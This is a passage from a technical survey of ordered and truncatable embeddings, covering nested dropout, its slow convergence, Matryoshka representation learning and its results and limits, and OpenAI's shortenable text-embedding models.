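bits, where $N$ is the size of the database, $\beta$ is the proportion of ones and $H(\beta)$ is the information in one bit. With their setting of $\beta=0.2$, each bit carries 0.72 bits of information, so a search among a million images with $R=32$ reads about 21 bits of the code. Correlations between bits would raise this number, but the measured search time did not grow with the length of the code, as one would expect if searches end early. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that longer codes improve retrieval, because a typical search never reaches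 most of the bits.

### Truncated codes for image compression

For compression, Rippel and colleagues trained a shallower network, with a single hidden layer of 1,024 binary units, on CIFAR-10. They reconstructed images from the first 16, 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 bits. The 1,024-bit reconstructions looked very similar to the originals, which take up 24,576 bits each, 24 times as many.

They also plotted error against code length for three alternatives. The first two used an autoencoder of the same design without nested dropout. One cut its unordered code short, and the other removed units chosen by Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that estimates each unit's effect on the error. The third was JPEG. Optimal Brain Damage is the most informative comparison because it tests whether sorting the units after training can replace an ordered objective. They acknowledged that JPEG is a poor benchmark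 here because its assumptions about natural images fail at 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded only that ordered codes were a promising approach to compression.

No uniqueness theorem covers the deep retrieval network or its binary code. Two runs could produce different codes, each with a reasonable order, and the experiments did not compare codes from separate runs. The experiments show that nested dropout can train deep networks whose truncated codes are useful. This is a weaker result than in the linear case, where nested dropout recovers one correct code.

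### Slow convergence in linear networks

Because a deep network may train slowly for many reasons, Bao and colleagues tested nested dropout on linear autoencoders, where PCA gives the correct solution, and found that it was slow there too. Sampling a prefix at each step adds noise to the gradient, which prevents the original algorithm from converging exactly to the PCA subspace. They therefore first made the algorithm deterministic by minimising the expected loss $\sum_m p(m)L_m$ directly.

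Gradient descent is slow when the loss rises steeply in some directions and gently in others. The steep directions limit the size of a stable step, and steps of that size make little progress along the gentle ones. The *condition number* measures this disparity as the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the minimum. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the $i$-th principal component. Bao and colleagues showed that stretching the first unit's weights meets a curvature of at least $2\sigma_1^2$. Rotating units $i$ and $i+1$ into each other is much easier, since it leaves the full reconstruction unchanged and affects only the prefix that ends between them. The curvature in that direction is at most $p(i)(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_{i+1}^2)/4$. The condition number $\kappa$ therefore satisfies

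$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{8\,\sigma_1^2}{p(i)\,(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_{i+1}^2)}$$

for every pair of neighbouring units. The denominator is the same product that set the penalty for a wrong angle in the earlier example with variances 4 and 1.

More units make this worse because a code of $K$ units divides both a total probability of at most 1 and the range of variances from $\sigma_1^2$ down to $\sigma_K^2$ among $K-1$ neighbouring pairs. However these are divided, the product of probability and variance gap is at most $(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_K^2)/(K-1)^2$ for some pair. The condition number is therefore at least $8(K-1)^2$.

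The table below applies the bound to equally spaced variances. The column for the best distribution gives the lowest value over all choices of $p$.

| Units | Best distribution | Uniform distribution | Geometric, $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,900 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 78,000 | 79,000 | 240 million |
| 500 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | about $2\times10^{27}$ |

Any prefix distribution with full support gives the same linear optimum, but the choice of distribution can change the time needed to reach it by many orders of magnitude. The derivation also shows that the best $p(i)$ is inversely proportional to the gap between the $i$-th variance and the next. In most real data the gaps shrink as $i$ increases, so the best distribution puts more weight on long prefixes, while a geometric one puts more on short prefixes. Setting it exactly would require knowing the variances in advance,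 and finding them is most of the work of PCA.

The equal-weight loss of Oftadeh and colleagues avoids starvation, so close variances are the main cause of the delay in their synthetic experiment. They also saw principal directions appear briefly in the wrong decoder column before moving to the right one.

### A comparison with unequal weight penalties

Bao and colleagues compared nested dropout with a different way of ordering a linear code. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, had proved that an L2 penalty (on the squared size of the weights) makes the decoder's left singular vectors match the principal directions. A user still has to compute these vectors after training. Bao and colleagues removed that step by giving each unit its own penalty coefficient, with $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2 < \dots < \lambda_K$. The loss is then lowest when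 the units with the lightest penalties hold the directions of greatest variance. If $\lambda_K$ is smaller than $\sigma_K^2$, every local minimum is global, and at each one the units hold the principal directions in order, up to sign.

Unlike nested dropout, this method loses some accuracy. At the optimum, the reconstruction scales the $i$-th component by $1-\lambda_i/\sigma_i^2$, so a coefficient equal to half the variance removes half of the component. The method does not converge faster either. All the coefficients must be smaller than the smallest variance, so those of neighbouring units differ little. For 100 units with variances 100, 99, and so on down to 1, the lower bound on the condition number is about 950,000, compared with 79,000 for nested dropout. Both values assume the best possible settings, and they are bounds rather than measured speeds, so the comparison is only a rough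 guide.

Experiments confirmed that both methods are slow. On MNIST with 20 units, the reconstruction error fell quickly as the networks found the right subspace, but the units took much longer to line up with the principal directions. Bao and colleagues then varied the number of units from 2 to 500 on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions. They counted the passes through the data until the average squared cosine between each principal direction and its closest decoder column reached 0.7. Both methods scaled poorly with the number of units. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, sped them up, but with large codes they still failed to reach the target within 50,000 passes.

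This scaling test mixes two possible causes of nested dropout's failure at large code sizes. The distribution was geometric with $\rho=0.9$ at every size, so the last unit in a 500-unit code survives with a probability of about $10^{-23}$ and gets almost no training. This lack of training may contribute more to the failure than the quadratic growth that no distribution can avoid. A run with equal weights would have separated the two causes.

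A different update rule, the *rotation augmented gradient* of Bao and colleagues, avoids much of the delay. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the reconstruction loss and adds a small rotation of the code, computed from the correlations between units. For very small steps, the rotation reduces these correlations without affecting the reconstruction. The rule was much faster than either penalty under ordinary gradient descent with momentum, so finding principal components by small steps is not inherently slow. But the rule needs a linear decoder that can compensate for the rotation, and it can't be used unchanged in deep networks.

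Even when an objective has the right optimum, training may not reach it, and the usual measurements do not show how far away it is. Bao and colleagues warn that the training and validation loss barely show the poor conditioning. A full linear code reconstructs equally well in any order, so checking the order requires measuring the error of individual prefixes or comparing the learned directions with a known answer, which is rarely available outside PCA.

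### Sorting the units for each input

Bertens (2016), in *Rank Ordered Autoencoders*, objected that unit sweeping significantly lengthens training and that a fixed order limits how a code can describe an input. His autoencoder sorts the units separately for each input by activation, largest first, and reconstructs the input from the top unit, then from the top two, and so on. A running sum produces all these reconstructions in a single pass, and the loss weights each one's error in proportion to the number of units it uses. He described the method as a deterministic version of nested dropout on the sorted output.

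Sorting suits sparse codes, including those with more units than the input has dimensions. Bertens trained 169 units on 7-by-7-pixel CIFAR-10 patches, each containing 147 numbers. Only a few units were active on a typical patch, although the loss had no explicit sparsity penalty. However, the method ranks the activations on each input without ordering the dictionary. As in an SAE with TopK, shuffling the units does not change the loss, so a unit's position in the list again has no meaning.

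Summing every prefix loss at every step removed the starvation that comes from sampling prefixes, but units that seldom ranked high enough to be active still learned poor filters. Bertens suggested that the error left for these units was too small for accurate gradients, or that they needed more training because they were active so rarely.

### Ordered coordinates in normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns data into simple random noise and back. One can compute the exact probability density it assigns to an input, but its code must have as many coordinates as the data because the network is invertible. Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, added a nested dropout loss to the usual training objective, the likelihood of the data, to make the first few coordinates serve as a summary. For this loss, the flow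 encodes an input, sets the coordinates after a random cut to zero and runs backwards to reconstruct the input.

The first experiment used three-dimensional data with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a flow with one linear layer. Without nested dropout, the average squared error was 0.321 when reconstructing the data from one coordinate and 0.240 from two. With nested dropout, the errors fell to 0.037 and 0.003, the same as for PCA, and the likelihood of test data did not change. A second version of the layer included a fixed random permutation, which interfered with the ordering. Its error from two coordinates fell only to 0.008, and the results varied more between starting points. Even in a linear model, how the weights are parameterized can keep training from reaching the ideal order.

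On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with 1,024 dimensions after padding, nested dropout greatly improved reconstructions from fewer than 250 coordinates, but the log-likelihood of test images fell by about 4%. The size of this drop is uncertain, because all four variations of the settings that Bekasov and Murray tried had a better likelihood than their first choice, and one did at least as well as the ordinary flow. They thought that large differences between runs might explain this. Starvation was not a problem here, because their geometric distribution was so flat that a draw reaches the last coordinate about 36% of the time.

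### Learning the prefix distribution

Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Nested Dropout*, replaced the hand-picked prefix distribution with a learned one. A cut at a random index is not differentiable, so the probabilities would receive no gradient. They instead multiplied the units by mask values that descend gradually from 1 towards 0 along the code. A temperature setting controls how steeply the values descend, and as the temperature approaches zero the mask becomes an ordinary cut.

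Learning the distribution carries a risk of its own. The full code usually has the lowest loss, so a network that could choose $p$ freely would put all the probability on the full length and turn into an ordinary autoencoder with no order. Cui and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the learned distribution and a fixed prior. If $\pi(m)$ is the prior probability of keeping $m$ units and $c_m$ is the remaining cost of doing so, the best choice is

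$$p(m) \propto \pi(m)\,e^{-c_m}.$$

Every length with a positive prior probability keeps a positive probability. But the probability of a heavily penalized length can still be tiny, and its gradients can be as weak as they would be under a badly chosen geometric distribution.

They tested the method on variational autoencoders, which learn a distribution over codes and can generate new images from it. They trained one network with 128 code units, which learned its prefix distribution, and truncated its code after training. For comparison, they trained a separate ordinary network at each length. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces.

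| Code length | CelebA, separate networks | CelebA, one truncated network | CIFAR-10, separate networks | CIFAR-10, one truncated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72.29 | 76.54 | 175.17 | 174.83 |
| 64 | 72.43 | 64.09 | 140.70 | 134.95 |
| 96 | 73.40 | 62.29 | 144.35 | 117.24 |
| 128 | 73.14 | 62.80 | 147.35 | 114.12 |

The single network did better at every length except the shortest on CelebA. But none of the image-generation baselines used nested dropout with a fixed distribution, so the table cannot show how much the learned distribution contributed.

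Cui and colleagues compared learned and fixed prefix distributions in image classifiers whose nested parts were groups of weights, so a user could shrink the network by dropping the last groups. The classifier with the learned distribution was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but it took 14.9 hours to train instead of 5.6. It also learned a probability distribution over its weights, which the other classifier did not, so the prefix distribution may not account for all of the improvement.

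## Matryoshka representation learning, 2022

By 2021, training on prefixes still had a practical problem. Summing the loss over every prefix length took too much computation for a long code with a nonlinear decoder, while sampling one length at a time could leave the last units with too little training. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), named after Russian nesting dolls, avoided both difficulties by summing the loss over a few lengths. It also used prefixes for a new purpose, which was to let users shorten embeddings, the vectors that a network computes once for each image or text so that other programs can classify, compare or search them. Searching longer vectors takes more computation, and users differ in the length they can handle. One network whose vectors can be shortened could replace a set of networks trained separately for each length.

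### The objective and its shared-classifier variant

Let $F(x)$ be the embedding of an input $x$, with $d$ coordinates, and let $F(x)_{1:m}$ be its first $m$ coordinates. For a classification task with $N$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, Matryoshka representation learning (MRL) minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{m\in\mathcal M} c_m\,\ell\!\left(W^{(m)}F(x_i)_{1:m},\ y_i\right).$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of trained prefix lengths, $c_m$ is the weight on length $m$, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The matrix $W^{(m)}$ is a linear classifier with one row per class and $m$ columns. Each length in $\mathcal M$ is double the previous one, so the number of lengths grows logarithmically with $d$. For ResNet50, a standard image network whose embedding has 2,048 coordinates, the nine lengths were 8, 16,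 32 and so on up to 2,048. Kusupati and colleagues set every $c_m$ to 1 in their main experiments.

Summing the nine losses adds little computation because they share one pass through the network. With 1,000 classes, the nine classifiers have about 4.1 million weights in total, and applying them takes about a thousandth of the 4 billion operations that ResNet50 needs to compute the embedding. Separate classifiers for all 2,048 possible lengths would need 2.1 billion weights.

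A variant, MRL-E (for "efficient"), halves the number of classifier weights by using a single classifier $W$ for all lengths. The classifier for length $m$ is the first $m$ columns of $W$. In BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, the output classifier already shares its weights with the table of word embeddings, so MRL automatically becomes MRL-E.

MRL-E is the closer relative of a sparse autoencoder. With separate classifiers, coordinate 5 has nine different sets of class weights, and its effect on the prediction can change from one length to another. With a shared classifier, the class scores at length $m$ are

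$$w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_mz_m,$$

where $z_j$ is the $j$-th coordinate and $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. Each coordinate makes the same contribution at every length that includes it. The sub-dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues have this structure too. They reconstruct an activation from the first $m$ latents of one decoder, so an atom keeps its direction whatever the prefix.

### Differences from nested dropout

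| | Nested dropout | Matryoshka representation learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix losses per training step | One sampled length for each input | The sum over all trained lengths |
| Trained lengths | All | About $\log_2 d$, such as 9 out of 2,048 |
| Weights on the lengths | Geometric, lower for longer prefixes | Equal |
| Loss | Squared reconstruction error | A task loss, such as classification error |
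| What reads the prefix | One shared decoder | One classifier per length, or one shared classifier |

The full-length loss trains the last coordinates on every input, which nested dropout does not do. Early coordinates still count for more. Coordinates 1 to 8 take part in all nine losses, coordinates 9 to 16 in eight, and coordinates 1,025 to 2,048 in only one. The marginal gains, as defined for nested dropout, therefore have a weight of 9 for the first group, 8 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the last. All coordinates in a group have the same weight.

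Changing the loss changes what the order of the coordinates means. A reconstruction loss favours coordinates that capture a lot of variance, whereas a classification loss favours coordinates that separate classes, even if they vary little. Rippel and colleagues had suggested combining nested dropout with supervised learning but left it for future work.

### Accuracy at each length

Kusupati and colleagues trained ResNet50 on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, they trained a separate ResNet50 for each length, with a classifier that used only that many coordinates. Two other baselines required less training because they started from an ordinary ResNet50 with all 2,048 coordinates. In one, the researchers fitted a classifier to randomly chosen coordinates. In the other, they applied singular value decomposition (SVD), the factorisation behind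 the Eckart–Young theorem, to the weights of the network's classifier and kept only the largest components. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Length | MRL | MRL-E | Separate networks | SVD | Random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.63 | 56.66 | 65.29 | 2.34 | 4.56 |
| 16 | 73.53 | 71.94 | 72.85 | 7.17 | 11.29 |
| 64 | 75.82 | 75.35 | 75.27 | 48.10 | 49.47 |
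| 256 | 76.47 | 76.22 | 75.71 | 74.59 | 72.43 |
| 512 | 76.65 | 76.36 | 76.18 | 76.78 | 74.94 |
| 2,048 | 76.80 | 76.51 | 76.87 | – | 76.87 |

One network with nested prefixes did at least as well as the separate networks at every length except the longest, where it scored 0.07 points lower. Ordering the code therefore had almost no effect on full-length performance, whereas in linear autoencoders it has none. The nested network's small lead at short lengths may arise because the losses on longer prefixes also train the shared network. However, each figure comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have been too expensive, so differences of half a point mean little.

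Sharing the classifier lowered accuracy by 10 points at length 8, the shortest prefix, by 1.6 points at length 16, and by about half a point or less from length 64 upwards. Accuracy fell because a shared classifier has to suit all nine lengths at once.

The SVD column understates how well compression after training works, because its scores come from compressing the classifier's weights instead of the embeddings. A second test used no trained classifier and gave each test image the class of the nearest training image. With SVD applied to the embeddings, the ordinary network scored 19.1% at length 8, 60.8% at length 32 and 70.7% at length 256. MRL scored 62.2%, 69.5% and 70.6% at the same lengths. Nested training therefore helped a great deal below about 100 coordinates, but from 256 upwards SVD did as well or slightly better without retraining.

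In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned embeddings into long sparse vectors instead of truncating them. They reported more accurate ImageNet retrieval than MRL, including with the ResNet50 that Kusupati and colleagues had used.

The 2022 experiments also covered larger models. For an image network trained on 300 million labelled pictures, and for ALIGN, which learns from 1.8 billion pairs of images and texts, the only comparison at short lengths was with random coordinates of the ordinary model, a weaker baseline than separately trained models. At length 12, MRL raised nearest-neighbour accuracy over this baseline from 27.1% to 53.6% for the image network and from 11.9% to 43.6% for ALIGN. For BERT, the experiments included a separately trained model at each of seven lengths, and MRL was slightly worse than all of them, by 0.12 to 0.54 points.

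The loss was larger in a test of zero-shot classification, in which ALIGN assigns an image to the class whose written name has the most similar embedding. With all 768 coordinates, the MRL version scored 62.3% on ImageNet, against 66.4% for the baseline, presumably the ordinary ALIGN model. It also scored lower on the other four image sets in that test. Ordering the coordinates thus barely reduced ResNet50's accuracy on the task it was trained on, but it may have lowered ALIGN's by about four points on a task that depends on how well image and text embeddings match.

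The results on unfamiliar kinds of images were mixed too. At full length, the MRL ResNet50 classified 3.6% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary ResNet50. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the MRL model scored 35.1% and the ordinary one 37.1%.

### Using short prefixes first

Easy images may need fewer coordinates than hard ones. Kusupati and colleagues built a cascade that classifies each image from 8 coordinates and stops if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it tries 16 coordinates, then 32, and so on. They chose the thresholds on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested the cascade on the other 40,000, averaging over 30 random splits. It reached 76.3% accuracy using about 37 coordinates on average. A separately trained network with 512 coordinates had about the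 same accuracy, and they described the result as a 14-fold reduction in the number of coordinates.

A fixed MRL prefix of 128 coordinates also reaches 76.3%, so a 4-fold reduction is possible without the cascade, which contributes the remaining factor of about 3.5. The average of 37 also counts only the last classifier used for each image. With separate classifiers, an image that stops at 32 coordinates has already gone through the classifiers for 8 and 16, and counting those raises the average to 62. MRL-E avoids this extra work because the scores for a longer prefix are the earlier scores plus the contributions of the new coordinates. With only 1,000 classes, the classifier needs very little computation compared with the network, so the saving matters mainly for systems with a very large number of labels.

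Search benefits more, because the number of operations grows with both the size of the database and the length of the vectors. To find images of the same class as a query, the program compares 16 coordinates of the query with 16 coordinates of each of the 1.3 million database images, keeps the 200 closest, and reranks them using all 2,048 coordinates. A full-length search takes about 2.6 billion operations per query. Making the shortlist takes 128 times fewer, and reranking adds only 400,000. The mean average precision of the top ten results was 65.27% with shortlisting and reranking and 65.20% with a full-length search.

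The measured speed-up was much smaller than 128-fold. Kusupati and colleagues reported a factor of 14 using HNSW, an approximate search method that follows links between neighbouring vectors without visiting the whole database. In their timings for this setting, however, HNSW took 2.05 seconds for 50,000 queries with 2,048 coordinates and 0.18 seconds with 16, a factor of about 11. With 8 coordinates it took 0.14 seconds, which fits the reported factor of 14. Reranking needs the full vectors, so the database still has to store them.

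The number of coordinates needed to make a good shortlist depends on the data. On a harder test with 4.2 million images from 4,202 classes, none of which the network had seen in training, shortlisting with 16 coordinates reduced the mean average precision from 17.2% to 15.2%. Shortlisting with 64 coordinates gave 17.1%, with 32 times fewer operations and a measured speed-up of about 6 times. To avoid having to choose one number of coordinates for shortlisting and another for reranking, Kusupati and colleagues also tried a funnel, which repeatedly halves the shortlist while doubling the number of coordinates. On ImageNet-1K, the funnel was nearly as accurate as a full search.

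### Broad categories and harder classes

Short prefixes are better at broad categories than at fine distinctions. Kusupati and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into 30 superclasses, such as garments, snakes and songbirds, with one more class for everything else. MRL's superclass accuracy was 85.6% with 8 coordinates and 90.2% at full length. Accuracy on the 1,000 original classes rose more than twice as much, from 66.6% to 76.8%. Accuracy on garments rose by up to 11 points between 8 and 16 coordinates, while 8 coordinates were already enough to separate songbirds well.

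"Matryoshka Representation Learning" concludes that the nested embedding captures the hierarchy of the classes. But the separately trained networks showed the same pattern, at somewhat lower accuracy, so a tight limit on embedding length can produce the pattern without nesting. Part of the pattern also comes from the scoring, because confusing two species of snake counts as an error among the 1,000 classes but as a correct answer among the superclasses.

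*Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the order of the coordinates matters. It reports that in three retrieval models trained with ordinary MRL and no information about hierarchy, the structure of the prefixes follows the depth of concepts in a multi-level taxonomy. Control runs with shuffled and reversed coordinates isolated the part of this correspondence that depends on coordinate order.

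Accuracy rose steadily as coordinates were added for only 244 of the 1,000 classes. For another 177 it rose and then dipped slightly, for 49 it fell before rising, and for the remaining 530 it showed no clear trend. Many of these irregularities may be noise, because each class has only 50 test images and a single image changes its accuracy by two percentage points. The separately trained networks showed no clear trend in 950 classes.

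Some failures at length 8 are easy to interpret. The network confused similar snakes, or focused on the wrong object in a crowded picture, labelling a doll in a sweatshirt as "sunglasses". In other cases the short prefix was right and the long one wrong. Choosing the best length for each image would give an accuracy of 81.5%, about 4.6 points above the ordinary network. This is an upper limit because it counts an image as correct if any of nine attempts succeeds.

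In PCA, a longer prefix never reconstructs an input worse than a shorter one. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so adding coordinate $z_j$ reduces the input's squared error by exactly $z_j^2$. A nested classification loss does not guarantee that a longer prefix will do at least as well on every input.

### Changing the weights and the encoder

The weights on the prefix losses do not affect the optimum of a linear autoencoder trained at every length, but they did affect the result in ResNet50. When Kusupati and colleagues doubled the weight on length 8, accuracy at that length rose from 66.6% to 69.5%, while lengths 512 and above lost at most 0.1 points. When they also raised the weight on length 16 to 1.5, accuracy at full length fell by 0.3 points. Equal weights were therefore a poor choice for anyone who cared about very short prefixes. The experiment does not show whether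 the weights moved the optimum or only changed how close training came to it.

Adding an even shorter prefix helped little. Four coordinates gave only 27% accuracy and six gave 59%, and full-length accuracy dropped slightly, to 76.4% and 76.1% respectively.

Another experiment began with an ordinary pretrained ResNet50. Training new nested classifiers without changing the network gave only 5% accuracy at length 8, because the first eight coordinates held no useful summary of the image. Retraining one, two and then all layers of the network's last block raised this to 36%, 55% and 60%. Most of the ordering of the coordinates therefore has to come from changing the encoder.

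### What the objective leaves undetermined

Many embedding models learn from pairs, such as an image and its caption, and their loss depends only on how similar the two embeddings are. This is called contrastive learning. In the Matryoshka version, the similarity at length $m$ is the inner product of the two prefixes,

$$s_m(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j(x)\,z_j(y),$$

often divided by the lengths of the prefixes to give a cosine. Suppose the coordinates fall into groups that end at the trained lengths, and rotate each group separately. Let $Q$ be the matrix that performs all these rotations. For a trained length $m$, its top-left $m\times m$ block $Q_m$ is itself a rotation, because no group crosses the boundary at $m$. Therefore

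$$\left(Q_m z_{1:m}(x)\right)^\top \left(Q_m z_{1:m}(y)\right) = z_{1:m}(x)^\top Q_m^\top Q_m\, z_{1:m}(y) = s_m(x,y).$$

Every inner product in the loss stays the same. The length of each prefix also stays the same, since this is the case $y=x$, so every cosine does too.

A group of two coordinates is enough to check this. Let $x=(2,1)$ and $y=(1,2)$. Their inner product is $2\cdot1+1\cdot2=4$. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives $(3,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(3,1)/\sqrt2$, whose inner product is still $(9-1)/2=4$. The first coordinate's contribution changes from 2 to 4.5, but this does not affect the loss, because the loss includes no prefix that ends between the two coordinates.

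The objective can therefore determine at most a chain of subspaces, one for the first 8 coordinates, a larger one for the first 16, and so on. Mathematicians call such a chain a flag. In *Nested subspace learning with flags*, Szwagier and Pennec (2025) describe the same freedom to rotate the directions within any group without changing the flag.

A rotation in $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ independent angles, or 2,096,128 for $n=2{,}048$. The nine groups have sizes 8, 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024, and the separate rotations within them have 698,048 angles in total, which remain free. Training at nine lengths instead of one can therefore fix about two thirds of the angles. The last group accounts for three quarters of the free angles. Training does not order the dimensions within a group as PCA would, because the loss is the same for an ordered group and a thoroughly mixed one. In nested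 dropout's terms, the distribution over lengths lacks full support, since 2,039 of the 2,048 lengths have zero probability.

A classification loss leaves even more freedom when each length has its own classifier. If coordinate 9 is replaced by $z_9+5z_1$, every classifier that uses it can compensate by changing its weights on coordinate 1 from $w_1$ to $w_1-5w_9$, and the classifier for length 8 can stay the same. All nine predictions are unchanged, although information from the first group has leaked into the second. The shared classifier in MRL-E cannot compensate this way, because its weights on coordinate 1 would have to be $w_1$ at length 8 and $w_1-5w_9$ at longer lengths. MRL-E therefore rules out such leaks between groups unless $w_9$ is zero, but it still allows any invertible mixing within a group.

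These calculations cover only the loss, and other parts of the system can still favour certain axes. The coordinates of a standard ResNet50 embedding are averages of non-negative activations, so the network cannot produce most rotated versions of its own embedding. It can still swap coordinates within a group, such as 9 and 12, without changing any loss, so their order is arbitrary. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, point out that regularisation or the optimiser can also order the axes, and that this order need not reflect how useful the axes are for the task.

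Other recent papers describe the gap in similar terms. *SpecMRL* (2026) notes that MRL does not explicitly put the more informative features first, and *MIC* (2026) notes that the contrastive version does not constrain how coordinates within a prefix correlate.

### Prefixes between the trained lengths

Kusupati and colleagues found that accuracy also rose smoothly at lengths they had not trained. In the nearest-neighbour test, 12 coordinates gave 65.9% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for 8 and 67.9% for 16. They took this as evidence that information spreads across all the coordinates, so that users can cut the vector anywhere.

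The smooth rise is useful in practice, but a group with no internal order would also produce it. Suppose the eight directions added between 8 and 16 coordinates have variances 8, 7 and so on down to 1. In PCA order, the first four hold 26 of the total variance of 36. After a random rotation, any four hold 18 on average. In both cases, 12 coordinates are better than 8 and worse than 16. Comparing the group's first four coordinates with its last four would distinguish the two cases, but the interpolation results use only the first four.

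The spacing experiment suggests that coordinates inside a large group are only weakly ordered by usefulness. Kusupati and colleagues trained a second network at 11 evenly spaced lengths (8, 212, 416, ..., 2,048). At length 16 it scored 61.1% in the nearest-neighbour test, against 67.9% for the network with doubling lengths. Its ninth to sixteenth coordinates come from a group of 204, and nothing in the loss rewards putting the best ones first. Part of the gap has another cause, since the evenly spaced network was already 3.8 points behind at length 8, where both networks were trained. At full length it scored slightly higher, 71.4% against 71.0%.

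### Training at every length

Adding the missing lengths would remove the freedom within groups, and for some contrastive losses this gives a result as strong as the one for PCA. The earlier proof does not extend to nonlinear decoders, but a contrastive model has no decoder. Although its encoders can be nonlinear, the loss combines their outputs only through inner products, so a version of the Eckart–Young theorem still applies.

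Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, start from the ratio

$$k(x,a)=\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)},$$

which measures how much more often an input $x$ and a context $a$, such as an image and its caption, occur together than they would by chance. One encoder maps $x$ to $d$ numbers, another maps $a$ to $d$ numbers, and the inner product of the two vectors approximates $k$. The best approximation in squared error keeps the $d$ largest components of $k$, each a product of a function of $x$ and a function of $a$. These functions play the role of principal components, and the best solutions for different $d$ are again nested.

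With a loss at only one length, the encoders recover the space spanned by the top functions. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) similarly proves that an encoder with uncorrelated outputs of equal variance is unique up to a rotation or reflection of its $k$ outputs if there is a gap after the $k$-th eigenvalue. With positive weights on all $d$ lengths, each output must match one function, in the right order and up to scale. *Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation* (2024) had already proved this for the squared-error loss, and Varıcı and colleagues extended it to any loss whose optimum is the right subspace at every length and whose solutions are nested and perpendicular. As in PCA, the components must have different strengths, and the weights do not affect the optimum.

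This theorem does not cover Kusupati and colleagues' method. The method trains at nine lengths, which could at best identify nine groups of functions, and it uses cross-entropy, for which the theorem does not establish that the best solutions are nested. Szwagier and Pennec show that such nesting is the exception. The best one-dimensional subspace need not lie within the best two-dimensional one in an outlier-resistant version of PCA, or in some methods for separating classes or finding clusters. When the best solutions for a loss are not nested, even the chain of subspaces is a compromise that can depend on the weights.

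The theory also gives a way to order some embeddings after training. If a contrastive model has found the right subspace, the eigenvectors of one $d\times d$ matrix, computed from the model's outputs, give the individual functions. Varıcı and colleagues compared this method with nested training on artificial data whose true functions they knew. In their hardest one-dimensional test, nested training with the squared-error loss had an error of 0.109, against 0.229 for ordering after training. With a loss that pulls matching pairs together while keeping the outputs uncorrelated, ordering after training had the lower error (0.153 against 0.233).

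Talukder and colleagues directly compared training at a few code lengths with training at every length, using linear autoencoders. On artificial data with 50 code units, training at every length recovered nearly all the principal directions. Training only at lengths 5, 10, 25 and 50 did not, as the rotation argument predicts. The comparison was not quite even, because only the version trained at every length also kept its decoder's columns orthonormal.

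They then trained a small nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits at all 16 lengths of its embedding. The classifier was nearly as accurate with the first three coordinates as with all 16. The average size of a coordinate was closely related to how well it could separate the digits by itself, with a rank correlation of 0.956. In a nonlinear network, each extra length requires another pass through the classifier, so the added computation grows in proportion to the embedding's length.

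## Truncatable embeddings in commercial and open models, 2024 to 2026

Companies that sell or release embedding models adopted the form of the method that trains only a few lengths, which takes less computation. On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released text-embedding-3-small, whose vectors have 1,536 coordinates, and text-embedding-3-large, whose vectors have 3,072. Developers who send text to OpenAI's service can use a new setting, `dimensions`, to get back a shorter vector. OpenAI described the shortening in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) as removing numbers from the end of the vector.

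The announcement compared the large model with text-embedding-ada-002, released in December 2022, on MTEB, a benchmark that averages scores on many tasks, such as search, clustering and classification. OpenAI reported that the large model, cut to its first 256 coordinates, still beat ada-002 at its full 1,536. In a forum thread, *MTEB benchmark for v3 small embedding model with 256 dimensions*, a user quotes the two scores from OpenAI's table as 62.0 and 61.0. This result combines the effect of truncation with the effect of a better model. The large model scores 64.6 at full length, so cutting its vectors to a twelfth of their length lowered its score by 2.6 points, less than its 3.6-point lead over ada-002 at full length. For the small model, OpenAI reported 62.3 at full length and 61.6 at 512 coordinates.

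Shorter vectors are cheaper to store and search but not to generate, because OpenAI charges by the amount of text. At launch the large model cost 6.5 times as much per token as the small one, but its vectors at 256 coordinates scored 0.4 points higher than the small model's at 512.

OpenAI's post at first attributed the feature only to "a technique". Prateek Jain, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on Matryoshka representation learning (MRL), complained publicly that OpenAI had avoided every name the paper used for it. According to Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI's product manager Owen Campbell-Moore replied that the company had based the models' training on MRL and that the missing citation was his mistake. OpenAI then added the citation. The word "technique" in its developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, now also links to the 2022 paper. The post does not list the lengths at which OpenAI applied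 the loss.

### Models trained this way, and their scores

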